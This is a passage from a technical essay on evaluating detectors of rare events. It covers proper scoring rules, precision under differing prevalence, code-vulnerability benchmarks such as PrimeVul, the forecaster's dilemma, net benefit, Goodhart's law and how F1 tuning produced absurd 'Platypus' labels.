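A scoring rule gives each probability a score once the outcome is known. It is proper if no answer has a better expected score than the forecaster's honest probability, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse one. Flores and colleagues note that expected calibration error is not a proper scoring rule. Van Calster and colleagues call AUROC semi-proper because the correct probabilities give the best expected value, but so does any set of numbers that ranks the cases in the same order.

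The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with an event counted as 1 and a non-event as 0. Lower is better. Suppose the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster states *q*. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score. The expected absolute difference, by contrast, is p + q(1 − 2p), which is lowest at q = 0 whenever p is below one half. A forecaster scored on it therefore does best by stating 0%, even when the real risk is 40%.

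The forecaster cannot change the first term, p(1 − p), and it is tiny when *p* is near zero, which is why Brier scores for rare events look so good. At 1% prevalence, always stating the base rate gives 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Always stating zero gives 0.01, since the squared error is 1 in one case in a hundred. Always stating 50% gives 0.25 at any prevalence, and a reader who compares 0.0099 with that figure will take it for an excellent result.

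The other widely used strictly proper rule is log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to what happened). The base-rate forecaster gets 0.056 at 1% prevalence and 0.693 at 50%, so log loss has the same problem. Unlike the Brier score, log loss gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for a case that turns out positive. Always stating zero is therefore the worst possible policy under log loss but nearly the best constant policy under the Brier score.

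### Measuring skill against the base rate

The remedy is the skill-score formula from the previous section, with the base-rate forecaster as the standard of no skill. A perfect Brier score is 0, so the formula simplifies to

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / (π(1 − π))

The table applies it to the constant forecasters and to three ways of turning the example detector's answers into probabilities. The first two ways give unflagged cases a probability of 0.1%, the true share of positives among them.

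| Forecast | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier skill | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.01000 | −0.01 | infinite |
| Always 1% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.00990 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Detector: 15.4% if flagged | 0.925 | 0 | 0.00861 | 0.13 | 0.033 |
| Detector: 30% if flagged | 0.925 | 0.009 | 0.00986 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Detector: 100% if flagged, otherwise 0% | 0.925 | 0.051 | 0.05050 | −4.10 | infinite |

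AUROC is the same for all three versions of the detector. The calibrated version's Brier score is only 0.0013 better than that of always forecasting the base rate, but this is a 13% reduction in error. Roughly doubling the probability for flagged cases loses nearly all of that gain. Stating 100% for them scores far worse than forecasting the base rate, because most of the alarms are false.

The detector finds 90 of the 100 events, but its forecasts have a Brier skill of only 0.13. The same forecasts have a skill of 0.41 on log loss, which weights decision thresholds differently. Flores and colleagues build on a result by the statistician Schervish that a proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the loss from errors over all possible thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold from 0 to 1 equally, so thresholds below 5%, where many decisions about a 1% risk would lie, get only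 5% of the weight. Log loss gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, so skill on one rule is not comparable with skill on the other.

A forecaster who gives the same probability for every case has a Brier skill of 0 only if that probability equals the base rate in the test set, which the formula uses as its reference. If the forecaster learned a base rate of 5% from old data and states it for every case in the 1% test set, the skill is −0.16.

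Combining places with different base rates has the opposite effect and can make a constant forecast look skillful. Suppose two districts supply equal numbers of cases, with prevalences of 0.1% and 1.9%. A system that gives every case its district's base rate cannot distinguish between cases in the same district. Yet its AUROC on the combined data is 0.73, because most positives come from the riskier district. Its Brier skill against the overall rate of 1% is slightly above zero. Scoring each district separately, against its own base rate, lowers the AUROC to 0.5 and the Brier skill to 0.

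## Choosing the test set and weighing the two kinds of error

An evaluator who assembles a test set also decides how common positives are in it, and that decision determines which constant system looks good. The detector in the running example catches 90% of positives and flags 5% of negatives. If it keeps those two rates on test sets with different shares of positives, it gets these scores:

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | F1 of always-yes | Accuracy | Accuracy of the better constant system |
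|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.950 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 0.154 | 0.263 | 0.020 | 0.950 | 0.990 |
| 10% | 0.667 | 0.766 | 0.182 | 0.945 | 0.900 |
| 50% | 0.947 | 0.923 | 0.667 | 0.925 | 0.500 |

Balancing the test set makes accuracy easy to interpret, because both constant systems score 0.5. But it also raises the F1 of always-yes to 0.667, and it makes the detector's precision look six times as high as it will be in use if only 1% of real cases are positive. The detector is more accurate than always-no only when more than half of its alarms are true, which at its detection and false-alarm rates requires a prevalence above 5.3%.

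### Converting precision from one prevalence to another

Call recall r and the false positive rate f (1 minus specificity). Flagged positives make up a share πr of all cases, and flagged negatives make up a share (1 − π)f, so:

**precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)**

*Language ID in the Wild* (2020), a study of software that recognizes the language of web pages, applies this formula to a classifier with 99% recall, 99% precision in testing and a false positive rate of 0.01%. Suppose 10,000 of the web's 100 billion pages are in the target language. The classifier finds 9,900 of them, together with 10 million pages in other languages, so its precision on the web is just under 0.1%. (The study calls the test set balanced. Its three figures fit together if about 100 languages had equal shares, but not if the target language made up half.)

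The formula is easier to use with odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × r / f

For the running detector, r / f is 18, so the odds that an alarm is true are 18 to 1 on a balanced set and 18 to 99 at 1% prevalence. A reader who knows a paper's precision and the prevalence of its test set can convert the precision the same way, but rounding can make the result imprecise. A precision reported as "0.99" on a balanced set could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which becomes 0.40 to 0.67 at 1% prevalence.

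When events are very rare, a detector needs an extremely low false positive rate to reach even modest precision. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) points out that if one case in 10,000 is positive, a precision of 50% implies an accuracy of 99.99%. A system that always answers no has the same accuracy as any detector with 50% precision.

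### When adding positives to a test set is sound

Evaluators have good reason to enrich a test set with more positives than occur naturally. Labeling 10,000 random cases at 1% prevalence yields only about 100 positives. An evaluator who can find 1,000 positives some other way and add 1,000 random negatives will measure recall much better with a fifth of the labels.

This is sound if recall and the false positive rate are the same in real use as on the test set. The test positives must resemble a random sample of the positives that the detector will be used on, and the test negatives must resemble a random sample of the negatives. Recall, specificity, the Peirce score and AUROC then have the same expected values whatever the mix of positives and negatives, and the formula gives the precision in real use. F1 and accuracy, like precision, need to be converted.

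Enrichment often breaks the condition. If an older detector found the positives, they are probably the easy ones, and the measured recall will be too high. If the negatives are healthy volunteers but the real test would go to patients with similar symptoms, the measured false positive rate will be too low. This error matters a great deal when events are rare. If f is measured as 2% when it is really 5%, the example detector's precision at 1% prevalence will appear to be 0.31 instead of 0.154.

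A balanced set can also contain too few negatives to estimate f precisely. Suppose the detector flags 5 of 100 negatives. The 95% confidence interval for f runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, which corresponds to precision from 0.36 down to 0.07 at 1% prevalence.

Developers can still balance the training set. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) trained models on equal numbers of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions but left its two test sets at 3.0% and 2.5% vulnerable.

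### PrimeVul and the search for vulnerable code

Researchers who study software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) have struggled with these choices for years. In the usual test, a model reads one function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) and labels it vulnerable or benign. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* that existing test sets made models look much better than they were, and built a new one called PrimeVul.

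To build PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues merged four older collections of functions, drawn from code changes that had fixed known flaws, and removed duplicates. The older collections labeled every function changed by a fix as vulnerable, although many fixes also tidy up harmless code nearby. Ding and colleagues cite an estimate that only 25% of the vulnerable labels in BigVul, a popular collection, were correct. They labeled a function vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function or if the public description of the flaw pointed to it. Hand checks found 86% of labels correct under the first rule and 92% under the second. They used the oldest 80% of the data for training and the newest 10% for testing.

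The test set has 695 vulnerable and 25,216 benign functions, a prevalence of 2.7%. Ding and colleagues trained five language models for code on BigVul and tested them on both BigVul and PrimeVul, then repeated the tests after training on PrimeVul. The scores below for systems that always give the same answer follow from the counts.

| Model | BigVul-trained: F1 on BigVul | BigVul-trained: F1 on PrimeVul | PrimeVul-trained: F1 on PrimeVul | PrimeVul-trained: accuracy on PrimeVul |
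|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 0.649 | 0.058 | 0.197 | 0.967 |
| CodeBERT | 0.629 | 0.045 | 0.209 | 0.969 |
| UnixCoder | 0.655 | 0.019 | 0.214 | 0.969 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.683 | 0.031 | 0.181 | 0.970 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 0.673 | 0.019 | 0.196 | 0.967 |
| Always "benign" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.973 |
| Always "vulnerable" | | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.027 |

No model matched the accuracy of always answering "benign", whichever dataset it was trained on. Four of the five models trained on BigVul also had a lower F1 on PrimeVul than always answering "vulnerable" would.

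Lower prevalence explains little of the study's headline result, the fall in StarCoder2's F1 from 0.683 on BigVul to 0.031 on PrimeVul. The accuracy and F1 reported for BigVul are possible only if about 4% to 7% of its test functions were labelled vulnerable. If StarCoder2 had kept the same recall and false positive rate when prevalence dropped to 2.7%, its F1 would still have been between 0.56 and 0.60. Most of the fall must come from PrimeVul's other changes. It cleans up the labels, tests models on newer code than they trained on, and removes duplicates. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions had exact copies in the training data.

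Ding and colleagues also consider F1 a poor guide, because it gives false alarms no special weight and developers soon ignore a tool that raises too many. They propose holding the false positive rate at or below 0.5% and reporting the share of vulnerabilities missed. At that limit, UnixCoder trained on PrimeVul missed 89% of them, while a system that always answers no would miss 100%.

Even PrimeVul's prevalence of 2.7% is probably far too high, since it takes its benign functions from the same code changes as its vulnerable ones, not from whole programs. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives one vulnerable function in 500 as an example for C code written by experienced developers. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, about 37% of UnixCoder's alarms would be true at PrimeVul's prevalence, but only 4% at one in 500.

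PrimeVul also has 564 test pairs, each containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which share at least 80% of their text. A model gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable function and clears the repaired one, so a system that always gives the same answer scores zero. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, got 12.9% of pairs right, compared with 22.7% for random guessing. With a simpler prompt, it flagged both functions in 72% of pairs.

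### Vulnerability tests in 2025 and 2026

Later studies use very different mixes. The test set in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) has 1,019 vulnerable and 5,032 benign functions, and the paper calls this setting faithful to deployment. At 17% the prevalence is still 84 times one in 500. The best model's F1 was 0.46, while always answering "vulnerable" would get 0.29. (To its credit, the paper includes dummy classifiers in its results.)

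*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports false positive rates of 15% to 46% for leading general-purpose models that judged single functions. At a prevalence of one in 500, a model with a 15% rate would raise about 75 false alarms for each true one, even with perfect recall. The exact rates deserve some caution because the paper argues for specialized security models and its test had only 150 samples, but even the lowest rate would be intolerable on a whole codebase.

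Paired tests are balanced by design, and a careless choice of metric undoes their advantage. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, scored the same answers in several ways. These are some of their results on 1,000 pairs, with the expected scores of three systems that ignore the code:

| System | Both functions right | Both flagged | Both cleared | F1 | Recall − false positive rate |
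|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2 | 0.111 | 0.819 | 0.051 | 0.672 | 0.092 |
| grok-4.3 | 0.254 | 0.530 | 0.179 | 0.667 | 0.217 |
| opus-4.8 | 0.177 | 0.533 | 0.271 | 0.628 | 0.158 |
| qwen3-coder | 0.102 | 0.411 | 0.453 | 0.524 | 0.068 |
| Always "vulnerable" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Always "benign" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0 |

Of the four models, gpt-5.2 has the highest F1, barely above the always-yes score, because it flagged nearly everything. Its F1 is well above qwen3-coder's, yet the two models get about the same share of pairs right. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs where the model flagged both functions, but only 0.16 with the share of pairs it answered correctly.

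Random guessing can score well on the share of correct pairs. A system that flags a random share q of functions gets q(1 − q) of the pairs right, the same as its average g-mean squared, and a coin flip outscored 65 of the 68 models tested. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of pairs that a model got exactly backwards. The difference equals recall minus the false positive rate, which is the Peirce score. Its 95% interval included zero for 37 of the 68 models. Most models tended to give both functions in a pair the same answer, which suggests that they were responding to the text the two versions share rather than to the repair.

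Paired results cannot go into the conversion formula, because the benign functions in these tests are all near-copies of vulnerable code. gpt-5.2 flagged 84% of them, but its false positive rate on ordinary functions could be much lower. Pairs measure whether a model detects the flaw itself. Estimating how many false alarms a developer would get requires a random sample of ordinary code.

A test can also deny credit to a system that always answers yes by requiring an explanation. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 265 real code changes that had introduced a vulnerability into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. An agent earned credit only if it explained the root cause. The eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that held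 the flaw but described a different mechanism. A test that scored only the location or a yes/no verdict would have counted those misses as detections.

Yang and colleagues do not report precision, because a finding that doesn't match the known flaw may describe another real one. *SoK*, a review from November 2026, reports that 94.5% of the flaws one AI agent system reported in a production codebase were real. That figure needs no conversion, since the system worked at the codebase's natural prevalence. If one function in 500 were vulnerable, reaching that precision would take a ratio of recall to false positive rate of about 8,600, compared with 18 for the running detector. The agents in the review validate their own findings, which is a very different task from labeling one function at a glance. Their recall is still unknown, because nobody can count the flaws that went unreported.

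### Judging forecasters only after the event has happened

A system that always answers yes scores 100% on a test set with no negatives. Accuracy on such a set equals recall, so the example detector scores 90%. Few researchers would build such a test on purpose, but the public often judges forecasters this way, by asking after a disaster who had predicted it.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy" under such scrutiny. Their examples include the economists who gained fame for predicting the financial crisis of 2007–08, and the earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012 after a trial over the lack of a warning. (The scientists won acquittal on appeal.)

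To show the effect, Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. One forecaster knows the predictable part and states it. Another ignores all information and always states the average, 0. An "extremist" knows the predictable part but adds 2.5 to it. The table gives each forecaster's average error, first over all observations and then over only those above 1.64, roughly the highest 5%.

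| Forecaster | All observations | Highest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| States the predictable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always states the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Adds 2.5 to the predictable part | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist's forecasts are absurd overall but score best on the extreme cases. This advantage disappears when events are highly predictable, because an informed forecaster then gets the extremes nearly right too.

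*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes an incentive for forecasters to predict catastrophes. A forecaster looks wise if the catastrophe happens, and nobody checks the forecast if it doesn't happen.

Keeping the non-events but giving events extra weight causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose an evaluator multiplies a proper score by k whenever the event occurs. A forecaster who believes the probability is p then gets the best expected score by stating kp / (kp + 1 − p). With k = 99, a forecaster who believes the risk is 1% should state 50%.

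Evaluators who care most about extremes can give more weight to high thresholds instead of weighting outcomes. For rainfall, they can compute the Brier score for thresholds such as "more than 10 mm" and "more than 50 mm", and give the higher ones more weight. Every day still counts, including the dry ones, so forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. In the simulation, the extremist again came last under scores of this kind. However, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were generally no better than an ordinary log score at distinguishing good forecasts from bad ones.

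Selecting cases by the forecast is safe. An inspector who checks only the alarms, as in the production codebase above, gets a fair estimate of precision but learns nothing about the events the system missed.

### How many positives a test needs

Recall depends only on the positives. If the detector catches 9 of 10 positives, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 56% to 99.7%, and adding a million negatives would not narrow it. If it catches 90 of 100, the interval runs from 82% to 95%.

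A perfect result on a few positives is especially easy to overrate. If a detector misses a share m of positives, the chance that it catches all n in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate still compatible with a perfect result, at the usual 95% level, makes that chance 0.05:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, which gives **m ≈ 3 / n**. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A detector that catches all 30 positives in a test may still miss one in ten, and showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes about 300 positives with no misses. For tiny samples the approximation slightly overstates the limit. With 10 positives it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

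The rule works for false alarms too. A detector with no false alarms on 300 negatives has a precision of 1 in the test, but its false positive rate could be as high as 1%. If its recall is 0.9 and the real prevalence is 1%, more than half of its alarms could be false.

Van Calster and colleagues mention early advice to test medical models on at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome, and note that more specific calculations now exist. Getting that many positive cases from a random sample requires 10,000 to 20,000 people at 1% prevalence and 50,000 to 100,000 at one in 500, which is why it is so useful to carefully enrich the test set with positive cases.

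Rare events also increase the amount of training data a system needs. Juba and Le (2019), in *Precision-Recall versus Accuracy and the Role of Large Data Sets*, consider classifiers with a precision above one half. Let ε be the shortfall from 1 of precision or recall, whichever is larger. They prove that

π × ε ≤ error rate ≤ 3 × π × ε

where the error rate is 1 minus accuracy. Suppose someone wants precision and recall of at least 90% at 1% prevalence. The error rate must then be no higher than 0.3%, and 0.1% is low enough to guarantee success. Always-no has an error rate of 1%, so the whole contest takes place between an accuracy of 99% and 100%.

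In standard learning theory, the number of training examples needed to guarantee a given error rate grows in proportion to 1 divided by that rate. For precision and recall, the number therefore grows as 1/(πε), so an event with a prevalence of 1% takes on the order of 100 times as many examples as the same target for accuracy would. Collecting more positives alone does not get around this, because it takes a vast number of negatives to rule out classifiers that raise too many false alarms. On data from drug discovery, increasing the training set from 50,000 to 950,000 examples raised the precision of a nearest-neighbor classifier from 0.48 to 0.95 and its recall from 0.46 to 0.64. (The theorem does not cover the running detector, whose precision is only 0.154.)

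### Putting a cost on each error

Net benefit, a measure from medical statistics, builds the consequences of each alarm into the score. Suppose acting on a positive case does an amount of good b, and acting on a negative case does harm h. Acting on a case with probability p is worthwhile if pb exceeds (1 − p)h. Call the break-even probability t. At that point tb = (1 − t)h, so h / b = t / (1 − t), and one false alarm cancels t / (1 − t) of a hit. Over n cases:

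**net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t / (1 − t)**

If acting becomes worthwhile at a 5% chance of the event (t = 5%), each false alarm cancels 1/19 of a hit. In the running example, 495 false alarms then cancel 26 of the 90 hits and leave 64 per 10,000 cases, a net benefit of 0.0064. At t = 20%, each false alarm cancels a quarter of a hit, and the net benefit is −0.0034. Always-no never acts, so its net benefit is 0 at every threshold. The table adds always-yes and the cautious detector from the earlier comparison, which has 80 hits and 80 false alarms.

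| | t = 1% | t = 5% | t = 20% | t = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-yes | 0 | −0.0421 | −0.2375 | −0.9800 |
| Running detector | 0.0085 | 0.0064 | −0.0034 | −0.0405 |
| Cautious detector | 0.0079 | 0.0076 | 0.0060 | 0 |

Someone who needs only a 1% chance before acting should choose the running detector, while someone who needs a 5% chance should choose the cautious one. The two detectors are equally useful at t = 2.4%, where the benefit of the running detector's 10 extra hits equals the harm of its 415 extra false alarms. At t = 20%, using the running detector is worse than having no detector.

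A detector beats always-no when its precision exceeds the break-even chance t, and it beats always-yes when the share of positives among the cases it leaves unflagged is below t. The detector in the running example therefore beats both for any t between 0.1% and 15.4%. Finley's tornado forecasts had a precision of 28%, and tornadoes occurred on 0.9% of the occasions when he forecast none, so his forecasts beat both for any t between 0.9% and 28%.

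At t = 50%, a false alarm cancels one hit, and net benefit becomes (TP − FP)/n. Accuracy equals this net benefit plus 1 − π, which is constant for a given test set, so the two measures rank all systems in the same order. For the detector in the running example, accuracy is −0.0405 + 0.99 = 0.9495. Choosing a system by accuracy therefore treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. At t = π, the threshold that corresponds to the Peirce score, net benefit equals π times that score, or 0.01 × 0.85 = 0.0085 for the same detector.

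People rarely consider the two kinds of error equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) note in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that in criminal sentencing, accuracy treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equivalent. They used a language model to sort the metrics in 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. At the two conferences that do not specialize in health, accuracy was the most common metric and appeared in more than half of the papers.

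Net benefit depends on prevalence, so an enriched test set inflates it. On a balanced set, the running detector has a net benefit of 0.44 at t = 20%, although it does harm at that threshold when the prevalence is 1%. The remedy is to insert the recall, the false positive rate and the real prevalence:

net benefit = πr − (1 − π)f × t / (1 − t)

### Decision curves and the guidance for medical models

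Few users can name a single value of t, so a decision curve plots net benefit over a range of plausible values. It has one line for the model and one for each constant system. Doctors call these constant systems "treat all" and "treat none".

Van Calster and colleagues draw such a curve for the ovarian-tumor model mentioned earlier, using data from 894 women awaiting surgery, 434 of whom had cancer. Surgeons can use the model to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Discussions with clinicians gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, and 10% is a common recommendation. At 10%, the model flagged 414 of the cancers and 164 benign tumors, for a net benefit of (414 − 164/9) / 894 = 0.44. Advanced surgery for everyone would have given 0.43. Because cancer is common in this group and missing it is far worse than operating too extensively, always-yes is the constant policy to beat. The F1 scores,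 0.82 for the model and 0.65 for always-yes, make the model's advantage look much larger than it is at this threshold.

The same data show how F1 and accuracy can mislead. The model's probabilities were too low on average, and there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities, every strictly proper score improved, but nearly all the summary scores for yes/no answers at the 10% threshold got markedly worse. A developer who relied on those summary scores would have rejected the correction.

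*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (The Lancet Digital Health, December 2025) judges 32 measures by two criteria: whether the measure is at least semi-proper, as AUROC is, and whether it either reflects only statistical performance or properly accounts for the costs of errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and only F1 meets neither. The guidance recommends that every study report AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome. Studies may also report recall, specificity and precision as extra description.

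Van Calster and colleagues also think that researchers worry too much about class imbalance, which they say people confuse with a difference in how harmful the two kinds of error are. They are correct that these are separate, since rarity describes the population and the harm of an error depends on the decision being made. This is a good argument against letting prevalence determine how heavily a miss counts, as the Peirce score does. But rarity still limits how precisely anyone can measure recall. Their guidance is for models that estimate a patient's risk, and they make no claims about tasks such as finding lesions in a scan, where there is no clear count of true negatives.

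A decision curve can show one model doing better at low thresholds and another at high ones, with no overall winner. For such cases, Flores and colleagues offer a single number, a version of the Brier score that averages the loss from errors only over a chosen range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. The user has to say which trade-offs are reasonable but does not have to pick one.

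## What happens when a system is trained or tuned to the metric

A reader who sees 99% accuracy on a rare event may assume that the system detects something. That mistake is easy to correct by comparing the score with that of a system that always answers no. High accuracy can also cause trouble earlier, when a developer trains a model to maximize it or keeps whichever threshold scores highest. The developer can then end up with a system that always answers no, even after starting with a useful detector.

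### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart's law describes the second failure. The economist Charles Goodhart first stated it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, reprinted as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. He wrote that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

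Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. The reader's mistake is not a Goodhart effect by this definition, because always-no scores 99% whether or not anyone has optimized anything. For the other failure, they offer four mechanisms, and each has a counterpart in the detection of rare events:

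| Variant | Mechanism | Example with a rare event |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest value of a noisy measure also picks noise | A developer tries many thresholds and keeps a lucky one |
| Extremal | The usual relationship between measure and goal fails at extreme values | The most accurate system available is always-no |
| Causal | Someone changes the measure without affecting the goal | An evaluator adds thousands of easy negatives to the test set |
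| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | A forecaster paid for accuracy withholds tornado forecasts |

Manheim and Garrabrant call one kind of adversarial case a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

The extremal variant fits training best, though not perfectly. When events are common, a more accurate detector is usually a better one, and this relationship fails only at the extreme. When events are rare, the relationship may never have existed. Finley's accuracy rose as soon as Stephenson began discarding his tornado forecasts by coin toss. In such a case, accuracy was a poor measure from the start, and optimizing it only makes the fault more harmful.

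*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. Replacing the detector in the running example with always-no is a case of the strong form, because accuracy rises from 94.95% to 99% while the 90 events the detector caught are now missed.

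### The threshold that maximizes each metric

Suppose a developer knows the probability *p* that each case is positive and only has to decide which cases to flag.

If a case has probability *p* of being the rare event, answering "yes" is correct with probability *p* and answering "no" is correct with probability 1 − *p*. To maximize accuracy, a system should therefore answer "yes" only when *p* exceeds 1/2.

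That rule is demanding when events are rare. At 1% prevalence, the odds that a case is positive start at 1 to 99, so the evidence for a "yes" must have a likelihood ratio above 99, meaning it appears more than 99 times as often in positive cases as in negative ones. The example detector's alarm has a likelihood ratio of only 18, which leaves a 15.4% chance that the case is positive. A developer who maximizes accuracy will therefore overrule every alarm, which turns the detector into an always-no system.

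Balanced accuracy ranks systems in the same order as the Peirce score, so its threshold is also the prevalence. This means that raising an alarm improves the score whenever the likelihood ratio is above 1, that is, when the evidence is even slightly more common among positives than negatives, however rare the event.

For F1, the best threshold is half of the best F1 that the detector can achieve. The proof is short if F1 is written as

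F1 = 2TP / (number flagged + number of positives)

Flagging one more case with probability *p* adds 2*p* to the top, on average, and 1 to the bottom. Adding to the top and bottom of a fraction raises it only if the ratio of the two additions is greater than the fraction itself. The extra flag therefore helps only if 2*p* > F1, or *p* > F1 / 2. Once the developer has found the best possible set of flags, every flagged case must be at or above half of that F1 and every unflagged case at or below it. (The argument treats the average counts as the real ones, which is accurate for a large test set.)

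Lipton and colleagues prove a more general version that also covers scores that are not probabilities. They compare the F1 from flagging a narrow range of scores with the F1 from not flagging it, and find that flagging is better when the odds of a positive in that range are at least TP / (TP + FP + FN), the ratio Gilbert used against Finley. When the scores are calibrated probabilities, this means flagging is better when the probability is at least half of the best F1.

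The detector in the running example satisfies the rule. Half of its F1 is 0.131, which is below the 0.154 probability that a flagged case is positive and above the 0.001 probability that an unflagged case is. A developer who maximizes F1 would therefore leave its answers as they are.

When a system is tuned to maximize F1, whether it should flag a case depends on the other cases in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a 0.1 probability of being positive. If every other case in the batch is less likely to be positive, the F1-maximizing rule flags it. If the batch has many other cases, each with a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3. The threshold is half that, about 1/3, so the rule doesn't flag the case.

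A detector that outputs only "yes" or "no" leaves a developer little to tune. Suppose instead that the running detector works from a numerical score, which follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both classes, and that its usual threshold gives the familiar 90% and 5%. At 1% prevalence, different goals then lead to these thresholds:

| Goal | Flag above | Hits out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
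|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 46 | 12 | 79% |
| F1 | 31% | 57 | 29 | 66% |
| Net benefit, acting at a 5% chance | 5% | 82 | 211 | 28% |
| Balanced accuracy | 1% | 93 | 710 | 12% |

Maximizing accuracy no longer produces a system that always answers "no", because the highest scores favor "yes" by more than 99 to 1, but the system still misses more than half of the events. All four rows come from the same detector, so if a paper reports only the tuned answers, its results mostly reflect the choice of metric.

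The F1 row also contains a judgment about costs that nobody made. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, show that maximizing F1 is the same as minimizing a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, with weights that the developer does not know in advance. Rearranging the formula shows what they are. F1 is at least *t* exactly when

(2 − *t*) × misses + *t* × false alarms ≤ 2(1 − *t*) × positives

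A miss therefore counts as much as (2 − *t*) / *t* false alarms, where *t* is the best F1 available. That is 6.6 false alarms for a detector with an F1 of 0.263, 2.3 for the version with a graded score, whose best F1 is 0.61, and 1 for a perfect detector. Under F1, a missed tornado counts for less relative to a false alarm as the detector improves, even though the miss is just as serious.

### How tuning for F1 labeled medical papers "Platypus"

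The same rule has the opposite effect on a bad detector, lowering the threshold as the detector's best F1 falls. A system with no information ends up flagging everything, because always answering yes is the best uninformed choice for F1. With a single event, the developer would see the tiny F1 and discard the system, but with thousands of labels, they may not notice it.

Lipton and colleagues came across this while assigning subject terms from a vocabulary of 26,853 to biomedical articles, using their titles and abstracts. They represented each abstract by its words, compressed the data to speed up training, and fitted a linear regression for each term. The compression probably erased some very rare words, which may have been the only clues to some rare terms. They then set the thresholds in three ways, to maximize micro-F1, macro-F1 (here the average F1 score across all terms), or the average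 F1 score per article.

The answers tuned for micro-F1 looked normal. Those tuned for macro-F1 attached several very rare terms to more than a third of the test articles. These are some of the terms they assigned most often:

| Term | Articles given the term | Best F1 for the term | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2,346 | 0.916 | 0.458 |
| Male | 1,472 | 0.806 | 0.403 |
| Phosphinic Acids | 1,401 | 0.00015 | 0.00008 |
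| Penicillanic Acid | 1,064 | 0.00085 | 0.00043 |
| Platypus | 980 | 0.00047 | 0.00023 |

Each threshold is half of the best F1, as the theorem requires. The system gave 980 articles the label "Platypus" because never using the label would score 0 for that term, and using it freely scores slightly more. Averaged over 26,853 terms, this raises macro-F1 by less than 0.00000002. A human indexer would find the labels absurd, but they do not lower macro-F1. Under micro-F1, which pools the counts across terms, the best policy for a rare term that the system cannot recognize is never to assign it.

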